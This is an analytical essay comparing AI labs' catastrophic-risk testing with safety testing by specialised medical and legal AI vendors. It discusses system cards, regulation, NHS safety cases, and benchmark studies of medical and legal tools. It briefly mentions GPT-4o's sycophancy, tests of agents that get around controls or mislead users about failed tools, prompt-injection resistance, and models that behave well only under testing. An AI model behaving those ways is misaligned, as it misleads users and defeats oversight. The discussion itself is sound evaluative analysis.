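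OpenAI has also changed the order of sections in its system cards. Catastrophic risk was the tenth section in September and the second in November. The section headings in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) place safety training and resistance to jailbreaks within that second section, as safeguards. This arrangement presents refusals largely as a defence against catastrophe, whereas the GPT-4 card concentrated on more ordinary harms such as hate speech. However, OpenAI may simply have tidied the layout.

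Anthropic's newest card has a similar emphasis, judging by the headings in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). After summarizing how Anthropic trained the model, the card covers biological threats, dangers from the model acting on its own, and cyberattacks, then safeguards and harmlessness, and then the safety of agents, including prompt injection. None of these headings names a profession. Anthropic does advertise performance in particular fields. The description of its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable 5.2 "sets a new bar in coding, finance, and the sciences".

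OpenAI made the same division in its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which describes a specialised model for the life sciences. The addendum puts three sets of tests on work in the field, such as medicinal chemistry and genomics, under "Beneficial Capability Evaluations". A separate part on catastrophic risk lists eight tests in biology and chemistry alone. OpenAI thus classes accuracy as a benefit of the product and dangerous misuse as the risk, though a drug company might well treat a wrong prediction about a molecule as a safety problem.

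### How the catastrophic-risk frameworks direct testing

Much of this testing follows from catastrophic-risk frameworks. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has the Frontier Safety Framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such a document. (METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.)

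Under the frameworks, a company generally chooses a few abilities that could lead to severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for each. It tests new models against the thresholds. When a model reaches one, the company has to add protections, which may include better security for the model's weights (the numbers someone would have to steal to copy it) and limits on who can use the model or what it will do for them.

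GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning it can, with the right tools, find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. At this level, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards even when only OpenAI's staff use the model. OpenAI encrypted the model's saved copies, monitored its work, and paused any internal job that didn't comply. The GPT-6.2 models are also rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, and the larger one, Astra, has reached High for AI self-improvement, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports.

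OpenAI's framework doesn't set a threshold for medical advice. A bad enough result in biology can oblige OpenAI to restrict a model, but a poor HealthBench score has no consequences under the framework. OpenAI may still choose to act on a poor score.

### Catastrophe or commerce?

These documents are fairly strong evidence that fear of catastrophe, more than the sale of general products, drew the labs' effort toward the model. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that all three labs in the IAPS review were founded partly to reduce large-scale risks from AI. They left the companies' values out of their analysis because it was unclear how values would affect the choice of research, and because the companies might become more driven by profit. OpenAI's controls on its own staff do not protect any subscriptions, and biology filters like Fable 5's annoy paying customers. OpenAI also monitors external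 use of Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever the model is using tools, which it says takes significant computing power.

The tests of honesty and autonomy are harder to assign to one motive. OpenAI checks whether Astra makes unauthorised transactions, loses data or gets around controls at work. Someone who worries about AI escaping human control would want those tests, and so would a company about to give an AI agent access to its email. Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections in OpenAI's own tests, compared with 96.23% for its predecessor, a safety improvement that also gives customers a good reason to buy the product.

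OpenAI tightened its controls on training and testing after a recent security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Companies often test for whatever went wrong last time, and neither fear of catastrophe nor commercial pressure is needed to explain that.

In their 2025 paper, Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and what they call "x-risk" ideology, a focus on unlikely events that could be catastrophic for humanity. The abstract of the journal version, *Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2026), gives the same totals of papers and says attention to problems such as bias has waned as commercial imperatives and existential risk have taken precedence. But counting papers can't establish why researchers wrote them, and Strauss and colleagues did not test the two explanations against each other.

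In spring 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and users complained that the model now agreed with almost anything they said. OpenAI admitted that it hadn't been running specific tests for this before release. The AI Disclosures Project thought competition for market share had pushed the update out too quickly. It also quotes an opposing view from Nathan Lambert, who thought OpenAI had made an honest technical mistake because its culture favoured useful answers over keeping people hooked. Lambert may have been right about the motive, but OpenAI had a detailed framework for catastrophes and still missed an everyday failure that users noticed quickly.

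Catastrophic risk is also partly tied to generality. A model that can do almost anything needs testing for bioweapons risks, unlike a program that only reads mammograms. By choosing to build general models, labs took on the dangers that their frameworks now address. The card for GPT-Rosalind-6 suggests, though, that ability matters more than breadth. OpenAI sells that model for one field but still tests it for weapons risks because it is good at biology.

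On balance, fear of catastrophe explains the tests in biology much better than commerce does. Commerce explains the research on human feedback and accuracy at least as well as fear does. Neither explains why there was so little testing in fields such as health, because a company worried about pandemics can also test its advice on asthma. OpenAI expanded both kinds of testing between 2023 and 2026, so there is little sign that one completely displaced the other.

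### Two sets of duties in European law

The law might be a simpler explanation. The EU's AI Act has one set of rules for providers of general-purpose models and another for AI systems with high-risk uses.

Under the EU AI Act, a company that provides a general model must document it, give information to the firms that build on it, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training data. If the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, the company must also test it (including by attacking it), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. These duties have applied since August 2025.

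The duties for high-risk uses look more like domain-specific assurance. The Act lists uses such as hiring, credit scoring and emergency patient triage, and also covers AI in many regulated products, including medical devices that need an outside assessment. The provider must manage risks in light of the system's intended purpose, design it so that people can oversee it, and state its accuracy. A firm that builds a triage tool on a lab's model would normally have these duties, and the lab would have them only if it offered such a tool itself.

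The original timetable already set these duties to apply later, from August 2026 for most of the listed uses and from August 2027 for regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest.

The Act therefore gives a lab a legal reason to work on the whole model first and leave particular uses to others. But the companies had already divided the work in much the same way before the Act became law in 2024. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI published its first in December 2023.

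An analysis for the California State Assembly similarly contrasts the "concrete, common risks" of software that makes automated decisions with the speculative, remote but potentially catastrophic risks of the most advanced general models. It raises the question of how the legislature should weigh the two. Labs face the same question when they divide up their safety budgets.

Labs also have fewer established methods to copy than makers of medical software do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that most AI-specific risk management standards predate today's general models and deal with narrow systems. It also finds that the labs' new practices often fit badly with established risk management and may even undermine it. A lab that wanted to provide assurance for a whole assistant would have to invent much of the method, though it could borrow from medicine for a single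 use such as telephone triage.

### The case for working on the model first

A lab could defend its priorities on non-commercial grounds by arguing that labs and deployers should each do the safety work they are best placed to do. Only the lab can change how the model trains, look inside it, or secure its weights. A hospital can probably test better than the lab whether a product gives the hospital's own patients good advice.

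Work on the model also helps deployers do their jobs. One of OpenAI's tests gives the model a broken search tool to see whether it misleads the user about the failure. A model that pretends the search worked is dangerous in both a law firm and a clinic. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, local testing can't show that it is trustworthy. Domain-specific evidence may not mean much unless the model is honest in these ways.

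The scale of the possible harm also matters. To use invented numbers, if a model had a one in 10,000 chance each year of helping to cause a pandemic that killed 10 million people, the average would be 1,000 deaths a year. But the 10 million deaths would come all at once, and the world couldn't learn from the mistake and try again. Many people would spend heavily to avoid that, even if it were much less likely.

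But the same arithmetic can favour work on the ordinary risks. If 10 million people a year ask an assistant about urgent symptoms and it fatally misdirects one in 10,000 of them, that is also 1,000 deaths a year. This risk is much easier to measure, and a lab may be able to reduce it more cheaply. A safety budget should depend on how many deaths the next million dollars would prevent, and none of the frameworks or system cards includes that estimate for either kind of risk.

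The division of labour between labs and deployers also doesn't work when people use ChatGPT directly. There is no separate deployer, so OpenAI or outside researchers would have to do any testing of the advice people get.

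## How specialised medical vendors test their products, 2023 to 2026

In England, the NHS expects any company that sells it patient-care software to make a safety case, even if the law doesn't treat the software as a medical device. The requirements come from two clinical safety standards, DCB0129 for the company that makes the software and DCB0160 for the hospital or GP practice that uses it. Both date from 2009, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, so they are much older than any product built on a large language model.

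The standards now apply to AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. Scribes commonly use the same models as ChatGPT and Claude, according to *New MHRA guidance on regulation of Ambient Voice Technology (AI Scribes)*, a summary of the rules by the law firm Bristows. An English GP may therefore use a model in a scribe that has a safety case and also use the same model in a chatbot without one.

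### From intended use to monitoring

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* applies the standards to scribes. For a company that wants to sell one to GP practices, the work goes roughly like this:

1. Intended use. The supplier states what the scribe does, such as drafting notes for a GP to check. Users can easily push a language model beyond that, for example by asking for feedback on the doctor's performance, so the supplier has to add safeguards that keep the output within the intended use.
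2. Hazards. The supplier lists the ways the scribe could hurt a patient. It might leave out something critical, or record a diagnosis as confirmed when the patient only wondered about it. It may do worse with some accents or speech disorders, and doctors may come to trust it too much.
3. Acceptance threshold. Somebody decides how many errors are tolerable. NHS England tells buyers to define measures of accuracy and to ask suppliers about errors and omissions, but it sets no maximum rate.
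4. Clinical testing. Buyers should look for validation by the kind of clinician who will use the scribe. Suppliers also need evidence of real benefit in the NHS setting they are selling to. A pilot can last up to four months and doesn't excuse the supplier from any of the rules.
5. Release. The supplier writes up its argument and evidence in a clinical safety case report. The practice then writes a safety case of its own, covering its own staff, patients and computer systems.
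6. Monitoring. The practice audits notes and tracks incidents. It should collect and analyse this data independently of the supplier.

The supplier of a note-taking tool has to give its safety case report to the practice. According to the NHS digital regulations service, makers of medical devices don't have to share the risk files they keep under ISO 14971, the international standard for device risk management. A practice can therefore see more of the safety documentation for a note-taking tool than for a regulated device.

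The system is weaker than the list suggests. NHS England keeps a registry of scribe suppliers, but the suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England only checks that their submissions are complete. In 2025 it held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers and safety officers, who consistently said the arrangements for enforcing the two standards were insufficient. NHS England also accepts that the standards don't adequately address AI. NHS bodies must "have regard to" the current versions, a weaker duty than compliance, but recent changes in the law would let future versions bind both NHS bodies and suppliers.

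### How many clean cases it takes

Suppose the supplier wants to claim that at most one note in 1,000 contains a serious error. It has doctors check *n* notes, and they find no serious errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of getting *n* clean notes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

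Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

To show that the rate of serious errors is below 0.1%, a supplier needs about 3,000 cases in which doctors find none. A hundred such cases only rule out rates above 3%. If the doctors find one serious error, the supplier needs about 4,700 cases to support the 0.1% claim, and if they find two, it needs about 6,300.

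If a doctor takes ten minutes to check a note and costs $150 an hour (both invented figures), checking 3,000 notes costs $75,000, far less than the $2 million assumed earlier for good evidence about one use. A lab could test 50 kinds of health question this way for under $4 million. At this price, the earlier argument that narrow health uses earn too little to justify gathering evidence doesn't hold.

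The low-cost test works only if the cases are independent of one another and resemble real use, the doctors spot every serious error, and the product stays the same. Three thousand notes from one quiet clinic are weak evidence of how the product performs on a noisy ward. To make the same claim separately for each of ten patient groups, a supplier would need 30,000 notes.

Studies of real patients avoid some of these problems but are usually far too small to establish a low miss rate. In the Dutch telephone study, the existing protocol missed one of 36 people with urgent conditions. The same method puts the upper bound on its true miss rate at about one in eight, so even a careful study of real callers couldn't show a miss rate below 1%. A study can include enough simulated cases if someone pays enough clinicians to grade them.

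### Hippocratic AI's test calls

Hippocratic AI has taken this approach further than any other vendor considered here. It sells voice agents that talk to patients by phone for education, follow-up and administrative support. Bhimani (2025), the company's chief medical officer, reported that 5,969 nurses and 265 doctors had evaluated 307,038 calls with its AI. *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, the company's paper on the method, describes three tiers of review in its abstract. Clinicians could flag anything from a minor inaccuracy to a significant safety concern, nurses at the company reviewed the flagged calls, and doctors settled the difficult ones.

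By late 2026 Hippocratic AI had run more than 775,000 test calls. *Safest Clinical Voice AI for Healthcare* reports these results for Polaris 6.0, the company's newest system: 99.90% correct advice, 0.10% wrong but harmless, and 0.00% each for minor harm, severe harm and death.

Domain-specific assurance needs figures like these, which cover a defined use, grade errors by how much harm they could do, and come from a very large sample. Nothing in the OpenAI and Anthropic system cards described earlier measures advice to patients on this scale.

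The sample is less informative than its size suggests. If all 307,038 calls had been independent and free of serious error, the upper bound on the rate of serious errors would be about 0.001%. But each clinician evaluated 49 calls on average, and one clinician's calls may resemble one another. In the extreme case where each clinician's calls count as a single test, the bound rises to about 0.05%. The calls also covered four generations of the product, so only some of them are evidence about any one version.

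Rounding also matters, because "0.00%" could mean any rate below 0.005%, or one in 20,000. Hippocratic AI's *Built For Trust* reports more than 200 million live interactions with patients. If the figures are per call, a rate just under one in 20,000 would mean almost 10,000 harmful calls in 200 million. The true number may well be far lower, and the company could settle the question by publishing the raw counts for Polaris 6.0.

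Hippocratic AI also designed, ran and reported these tests itself. It has a commercial reason to test, since a hospital is unlikely to let a machine phone its patients without some evidence that it is safe. This commercial pressure differs from the kind described in the thesis, and it pushes a company to show that its product is safe.

The company acknowledges that test calls miss things. *Perfecting Human–AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), another of its papers, notes that real calls have poor audio, patients who hint at what they mean, and people who change language halfway through. It argues that a single language model can't be safe enough for healthcare. Polaris 6.0 therefore has 30 "specialist supervisors" alongside its main model, as well as 142 monitors for live use.

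Hippocratic AI has also narrowed its agents' job. They do not diagnose or prescribe, and they are supposed to pass a call to a human nurse as soon as one is needed. If a patient mentions that her chest feels tight, the agent has to recognise that she needs the nurse, but it doesn't have to decide between a strained muscle and a heart attack. The miss rate still matters, but this task is much easier to define and test than answering whatever she asks.

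### Staying out of device regulation

Avoiding diagnosis has legal advantages as well. In July 2026 Britain's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), explained which scribes count as medical devices. MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) gives nine examples, including these:

| What the scribe does | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Transcribes or summarises a consultation for the doctor to check | No |
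| Suggests clinical codes for conditions that someone named aloud | No |
| Drafts a discharge letter from the patient's record | No |
| Offers "generated insights" with possible diagnoses | Yes |
| Only summarises, but its maker claims that it guides diagnosis | Yes |
| Orders tests without a doctor's approval | Yes |

The summariser whose maker claims that it guides diagnosis differs from the plain summariser in the first row only in its marketing. A vendor can therefore stay outside device law by limiting both what its product does and what it says about the product but, as in the US, a disclaimer alone isn't enough.

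The rules used to be stricter. In a June 2025 notice, NHS England required at least Class I device status for any scribe that summarised consultations, according to a summary by SSLMCs, a group of local committees that represent English GPs. Class I is the lowest class and needs no certification by an outside body, but device makers must monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents to the MHRA. Makers of plain scribes no longer have those duties under device law.

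The Royal College of Physicians objected that scribes do more than transcribe, since they use generative AI to identify, interpret and prioritise information. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that the decision dismayed doctors and patient advocates, who argued that it relied on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they weren't trained to assess.

They have a point. A doctor's check is the main protection in all the exempt examples, and an omission is hard to spot in a tidy note. Suppose a scribe makes a serious error in 2% of notes and doctors catch nine in ten of these errors. Errors remain in 0.2% of notes, twice the threshold in the earlier calculation. If doctors grow used to the scribe and catch only seven in ten, the figure rises to 0.6%, even though the software hasn't changed. A supplier would have to test the doctor and the scribe together to detect this.

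Doctors may also struggle to find out what they are buying. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, a 2025 review of scribes available in the UK, reports in its abstract that clinicians had little support for verifying vendors' claims about regulatory status or data governance.

Still, the MHRA's decision did not remove the need for a safety case, because the NHS standards apply to a scribe in either category. Much of the demand for domain-specific assurance in this market comes from the customer, who can keep asking for it after the device regulator has reduced its role.

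Tools that answer doctors' questions are harder to classify. OpenEvidence, which draws on medical literature, is the best known in the United States. The company estimates that 40% of physicians use it, according to *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026). Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a Boston medical centre, told Spichak that he sees OpenEvidence and its rival UpToDate as reference materials. In Britain, software that only provides reference information may fall outside medical device law, because the doctor relies on her own knowledge to decide. But OpenEvidence does more than provide reference information, because it can also suggest care and medication options.

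### Do the specialised tools give better answers?

Two studies tried to answer this in June 2026, and they reached opposite conclusions.

*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) began as a preprint. The team, from the hospital system NYU Langone, gave OpenEvidence, UpToDate Expert AI and three general models questions from MedQA and from OpenAI's HealthBench, and the general models scored higher. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, one scathing reviewer objected that one OpenAI model was grading another on a test that OpenAI had written, and that the questions might have been in the general models' training data.

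In response, the researchers took 100 questions that clinicians had asked NYU Langone's in-house version of GPT during routine care. Twelve doctors, who didn't know which system had written which answer, scored the answers from 1 to 4 on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. Among the general models, Gemini averaged 3.62, GPT 3.54 and Claude 3.52. The clinical tools OpenEvidence and UpToDate averaged 3.24 and 3.17. Google's AI Overview, the free summary that appears above search results, scored 3.27. All 12 doctors ranked the three general models above both clinical tools.

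*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence. Specialists in the relevant field compared pairs of answers without knowing which system had produced them, and said which was better. The main measure was the "win difference", the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +25 points, Claude −2, Gemini −2 and GPT-5.5 −21. OpenEvidence's lead was largest on source quality, where it scored +39.

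| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the real questions | A hospital's in-house GPT | OpenEvidence |
| Graders | 12 doctors | 149 doctors, with matching specialties |
| Task | Score each answer from 1 to 4 | Choose between two answers |
| Access to OpenEvidence | Through its website | Through an API |
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
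| Higher rated | General models | OpenEvidence |

In both studies, the kind of product that supplied the questions performed best. Feng and colleagues suggest that doctors may take different problems to different tools. Rodman, for example, looks up a drug dose in OpenEvidence but takes a tricky case to a general model for a second opinion.

That can't be the whole explanation, because both teams also used questions from HealthBench and still disagreed. In the second study, OpenEvidence led on those questions too, by a smaller margin. Presentation may explain part of the disagreement. In the NYU study, OpenEvidence scored only 2.84 for clarity, compared with an average of about 3.37 on the other three criteria if the overall score was a plain average of all four. Feng and colleagues took OpenEvidence's answers from the API, partly to avoid problems with copying them from the website, and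 showed every answer in identical formatting. Length mattered too, since doctors tended to prefer longer answers and GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter one in 83% of its comparisons. However, OpenEvidence had a positive win difference even when its own answer was shorter.

Each study also has an actual or alleged conflict of interest. OpenEvidence collected the data for the second study and paid the doctors who took part. None of the researchers is affiliated with the company, which shared the data with them for release. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 doctors, and 1.2% completed the survey. About half of the graders had OpenEvidence accounts, but those without accounts also preferred OpenEvidence's answers.

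OpenEvidence demanded that *Nature Medicine* retract the NYU study. It said the researchers had asked for access to its API to power a competing product, and that it had refused. Eric Oermann, the senior researcher, told Spichak that the team stood by its results and had disclosed its relevant interests. If OpenEvidence's account is right, the refusal may help explain why the researchers had to use the website.

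Other evidence is inconclusive. A reviewer of the NYU study pointed to another safety benchmark, NOHARM, on which a specialised model narrowly beat the best mass-market one. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, the medical models other than Google's MedGemma-27B did no better than several general ones, but the models also differed in age and size. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since both June studies, and OpenEvidence has presumably changed too.

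Being specialised is therefore not enough to show that a tool is safer. If the NYU result is right, a hospital that bought OpenEvidence for better answers made a mistake, and a patient might do better with an ordinary assistant. Improving one general model would also have done more for medical accuracy than building a medical product, which would considerably weaken the case against the labs.

Doctors' preferences don't measure how often a system makes errors. A system can win most comparisons and still give a dangerous dose once in 200 answers. The NYU doctors also flagged harmful content and invented facts, and found no significant difference between the systems. But with only 100 questions, even a system that gave no harmful answers would have an upper bound of 3% on its rate of harmful answers. Neither study followed patients. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, told Spichak there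 was insufficient evidence that any of these systems improves patient outcomes.

The evidence Hippocratic AI has published comes closer to showing that its product is safe than either study of OpenEvidence does. Both companies sell to medicine, so the difference has more to do with their products than with their market. Hippocratic AI's agents phone patients with no doctor on the line to catch mistakes, whereas OpenEvidence's users are doctors who can check its references.

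### Woebot's closure

Woebot Health shut down its therapy chatbot around the start of July 2025, even though the product was narrower than any general assistant. The chatbot guided people through conversations based on cognitive behavioural therapy, a standard treatment for anxiety and depression. Aguilar (2025), in *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*, reports that the company's founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting regulatory requirements. She also thought AI was moving faster than the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could regulate it, according to STAT's *Why a pioneering therapy chatbot shut down* (2025).

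A notice in DiMe's *Woebot Case Study* says that the FDA had not evaluated, cleared or approved Woebot's products for adults, adolescents and new mothers. So the expense was apparently in getting approval rather than maintaining it.

A company planning a trial in early 2025 would have had to guess at some of what the FDA would expect. In November 2025, four months after the closure, the FDA's advisers discussed a hypothetical prescription therapy chatbot for depression that ran on a large language model. Orrick's *FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee Considers Generative AI Therapy Chatbots for Depression* (2025) describes their recommendations on the evidence such a product should need before sale, how its maker should monitor it afterwards, and what its label should say.

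Woebot's founder blames the regulator, and her explanation fits the incentives, though founders of failed companies have every reason to say this and Woebot may not have earned enough. A company that sells therapy has to say so, and that claim brings regulatory duties. The maker of a general assistant can let people talk through the same anxious thoughts without claiming to treat anything. If the cost of proof falls mainly on companies that state their product's medical purpose, some of them will close, and some of their users will presumably turn to ChatGPT.

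Woebot is therefore a better example of the regulatory explanation than of the commercial one. It also complicates the idea that labs passed domain-specific assurance to specialised vendors. Vendors can only take on that work if they can afford to finish it, which is harder when a rival doesn't have to do any of it.

### When the model underneath changes

Vendors that rent their models also depend on the labs' release schedules. The MHRA notes that scribes increasingly run on general-purpose models, and a lab may replace such a model several times during a hospital's contract. *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter to NHS leaders from NHS England and the MHRA, says that contracts should give hospitals the right to monitor performance and deal with new risks, including "at AI model update milestones".

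A vendor whose model changes twice a year would need 6,000 new clean cases each year to keep supporting a bound of 0.1%, which would cost $150,000 on the invented figures above. A vendor with a few large customers can pay that, but it can't retest after a change it doesn't know about.

Buyers of specialised products can also be unable to check whether a published test result applies to the current system. When Feng and colleagues tested OpenEvidence, its API had no version number, so they could record only that they had used whatever was available on 15 June 2026.

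Hippocratic AI presents Polaris as its own family of models and publishes results by version, so it can presumably decide for itself when a new version is ready. Few scribe vendors are likely to have that much control.

An update could also change what a product does. The MHRA warns that software built on generative AI sometimes acts outside its intended purpose even when users don't ask it to. A scribe that has only summarised might start adding a likely diagnosis to its notes because the new model more often adds information that wasn't requested. The MHRA's view is that unintended outputs don't automatically make the scribe a medical device, but it expects the manufacturer to design the product to behave consistently with its stated purpose. If the vendor doesn't notice the change, the hospital's own audits may be the only remaining way to catch it.

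## How specialised legal vendors test their products, 2023 to 2026

A company can sell legal research software in the United States without showing any regulator that it works. The legal field has no equivalent of the FDA or the NHS safety standards, and the duty of care rests on the lawyer who uses the software. Most states have adopted some version of the American Bar Association's model rules, which require lawyers to be competent and to supervise non-lawyers who help them. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) apply both duties to AI in *Hallucination-Free?*.

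Vendors also hold lawyers responsible for work done with AI tools. Thomson Reuters owns the legal database Westlaw and sells the AI assistant CoCounsel. Colbert (2026), writing as head of the company's litigation products in *If You Can't Verify It, You Can't Sign It*, said that lawyers have always been accountable for their work and that using an AI tool does not change this.

Law is therefore a useful contrast with medicine. If specialising in one field were enough to produce domain-specific assurance, legal vendors should have published good evidence by now, even though nobody requires them to.

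### How the tools try to prevent false citations

A language model working from memory may invent a case to support its answer, complete with a plausible citation. Legal vendors mainly try to prevent this with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which works roughly like this:

1. The software searches a database that the vendor controls, such as Westlaw's collection of cases and statutes, for passages related to the question.
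2. It gives those passages to a language model along with the question, and the model writes an answer based on them.
3. The answer links to its sources, so the lawyer can open and read them.
4. Some products also check the citations. Westlaw, for example, flags cases that are no longer good law on at least one point.

People work on the database too. Thomson Reuters says more than 650 lawyers write and edit the guides in its Practical Law service.

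Each step can go wrong. When Magesh and colleagues asked LexisNexis's tool, Lexis+ AI, about the "moral wrong doctrine", it relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated term that sounds similar. A search can also return a passage from the wrong state or from a decision that a higher court has overruled. Even the citation check may make errors harder to catch. Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a claim from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software was suppressing links to flagged cases, which would leave lawyers with no source for the claims most likely to be false.

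### A real case, misstated

One of Westlaw's answers concerned *Robers v. United States*, a Supreme Court case about a fraudulent loan. According to the answer, *Robers* established that when a lender receives the collateral for such a loan, part of the loan money has been returned. The Court had held the opposite, that the property that must be returned is what the bank lost, which doesn't include the collateral.

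A public defender quoted in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that both Westlaw's and LexisNexis's AI can cite real cases that don't say what the tools claim. When asked whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity, for example, such a tool might give a reasonable-sounding answer and cite a case that is about the right subject but doesn't support the answer. Checking that the citation is real wouldn't reveal the mistake, so the lawyer has to read the opinion.

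LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". The claim could be true in the narrow sense that every link leads to a real document. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could meet that standard by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer.

### The Stanford study

Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, tested three legal products between March and May 2024. They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly beforehand, to avoid any suspicion that they had picked questions the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation, 70 depended on the jurisdiction or on recent changes in the law, 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false premise.

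They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support the claim. They counted it as incomplete if the tool declined to respond or stated the law correctly without citing anything. The last column below shows hallucinations as a share of the answers that weren't incomplete.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, excluding incomplete answers |
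|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Ask Practical Law AI looks as reliable as Lexis+ AI in the fourth column only because it so rarely gave a complete answer. Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words to Lexis+ AI's 219, so each answer had more chances to contain a mistake. All three hallucinated less than GPT-4 did when it answered without looking anything up. That comparison shows the benefit of searching a database more than that of using a legal product, because a general assistant can now search the web.

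Thomson Reuters objected that its own testing found about 90% accuracy on the kinds of questions its customers ask, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters* (2024). That could be right, since Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions and didn't claim to measure the error rate in ordinary use, which only the vendors have the data to estimate. But Thomson Reuters had refused them access to the Westlaw tool three times, and granted it only after they published their first results on the other products. Even at 90% accuracy, one answer in ten is inaccurate, which is more than a customer would expect from a company that said it avoided hallucinations.

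LexisNexis released a new version of its tool after the tests, commenting that "our promise is not perfection". All the products have since changed, so the figures in the table are out of date.

### Legal products against general assistants

Vals AI, a company that tests AI products, published its first comparison of legal tools in February 2025. The comparison covered seven tasks, such as summarising documents and answering questions about them. Legal IT Insider's *Harvey and CoCounsel receive top scores* reports that Harvey, a start-up that sells AI to law firms, entered six of the tasks and came first in five, while CoCounsel won the sixth. Afterwards, the most common request to Vals AI was to include general assistants.

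In October 2025, Vals AI's *VLAIR* compared ChatGPT with three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and with lawyers working without generative AI. Large law firms supplied 200 research questions with model answers. Lawyers and law librarians graded the responses without knowing who or what had written them. Accuracy made up 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and presentation 10%.

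The legal products averaged 80% for accuracy, the same as ChatGPT. They scored six points higher for their sources, which is worth 2.4 points in the overall score because sources count for 40% of it. All four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%.

ChatGPT did better on sources when a question needed very recent information, which it could find on the web. Scores on questions involving several jurisdictions were 14 points lower on average, but ChatGPT did as well on these as on the rest. There were only 14 such questions, so this could easily be luck.

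The scoring may have favoured ChatGPT a little. When ChatGPT couldn't find a particular judgment or law, it reported this and then answered from its general knowledge, which sometimes earned partial credit. Under the Stanford definitions, such an answer would be incomplete even if it were correct. A lawyer who needs something to cite in court would probably also consider it incomplete.

The comparison's biggest weakness is its limited participation. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders were missing. Vals AI tests products only with the vendor's consent and lets vendors withdraw before publication. The vendors that had signed up for legal research in the first report opted out once it became a separate study. Vendors that expect to do badly have good reason to stay away, so the published scores may overstate how well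 legal products perform in general.

Stanford researchers tested the two largest publishers again in *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026). They used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about whether a state's unemployment insurance law contains a particular provision. The correct answers came from a survey that lawyers at the US Department of Labor compile by hand.

| System | Accuracy | Share of real provisions it found | Share of its "yes" answers that were right |
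|---|---|---|---|
| Answering "yes" every time | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 91% | 50% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 29% | 69% |
| General model with ordinary RAG | 66% | 81% | 57% |
| STARA, a research tool from Stanford | 83% | 87% | 76% |

Westlaw and Lexis+ AI both did worse than a general model with an ordinary search system. Westlaw reported many laws that didn't exist, which wastes a lawyer's time. Lexis+ AI missed 71% of the laws that did exist. This is arguably worse, because a lawyer can check a citation by opening it but has no citation to open for a law the tool missed.

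STARA, also a specialised tool, tracks the structure of a legal code and gives the model the definitions and cross-references that apply to each passage. Specialisation can therefore improve accuracy a lot if it changes how the software processes legal text. However, Afane and colleagues include people who helped build STARA, and Westlaw's limit of 300 characters per question forced them to leave out most of the background they gave the other systems. They also found that the government's lawyers had missed some provisions. Correcting for this raised STARA's accuracy to 92%, but they didn't make the same correction for the commercial products.

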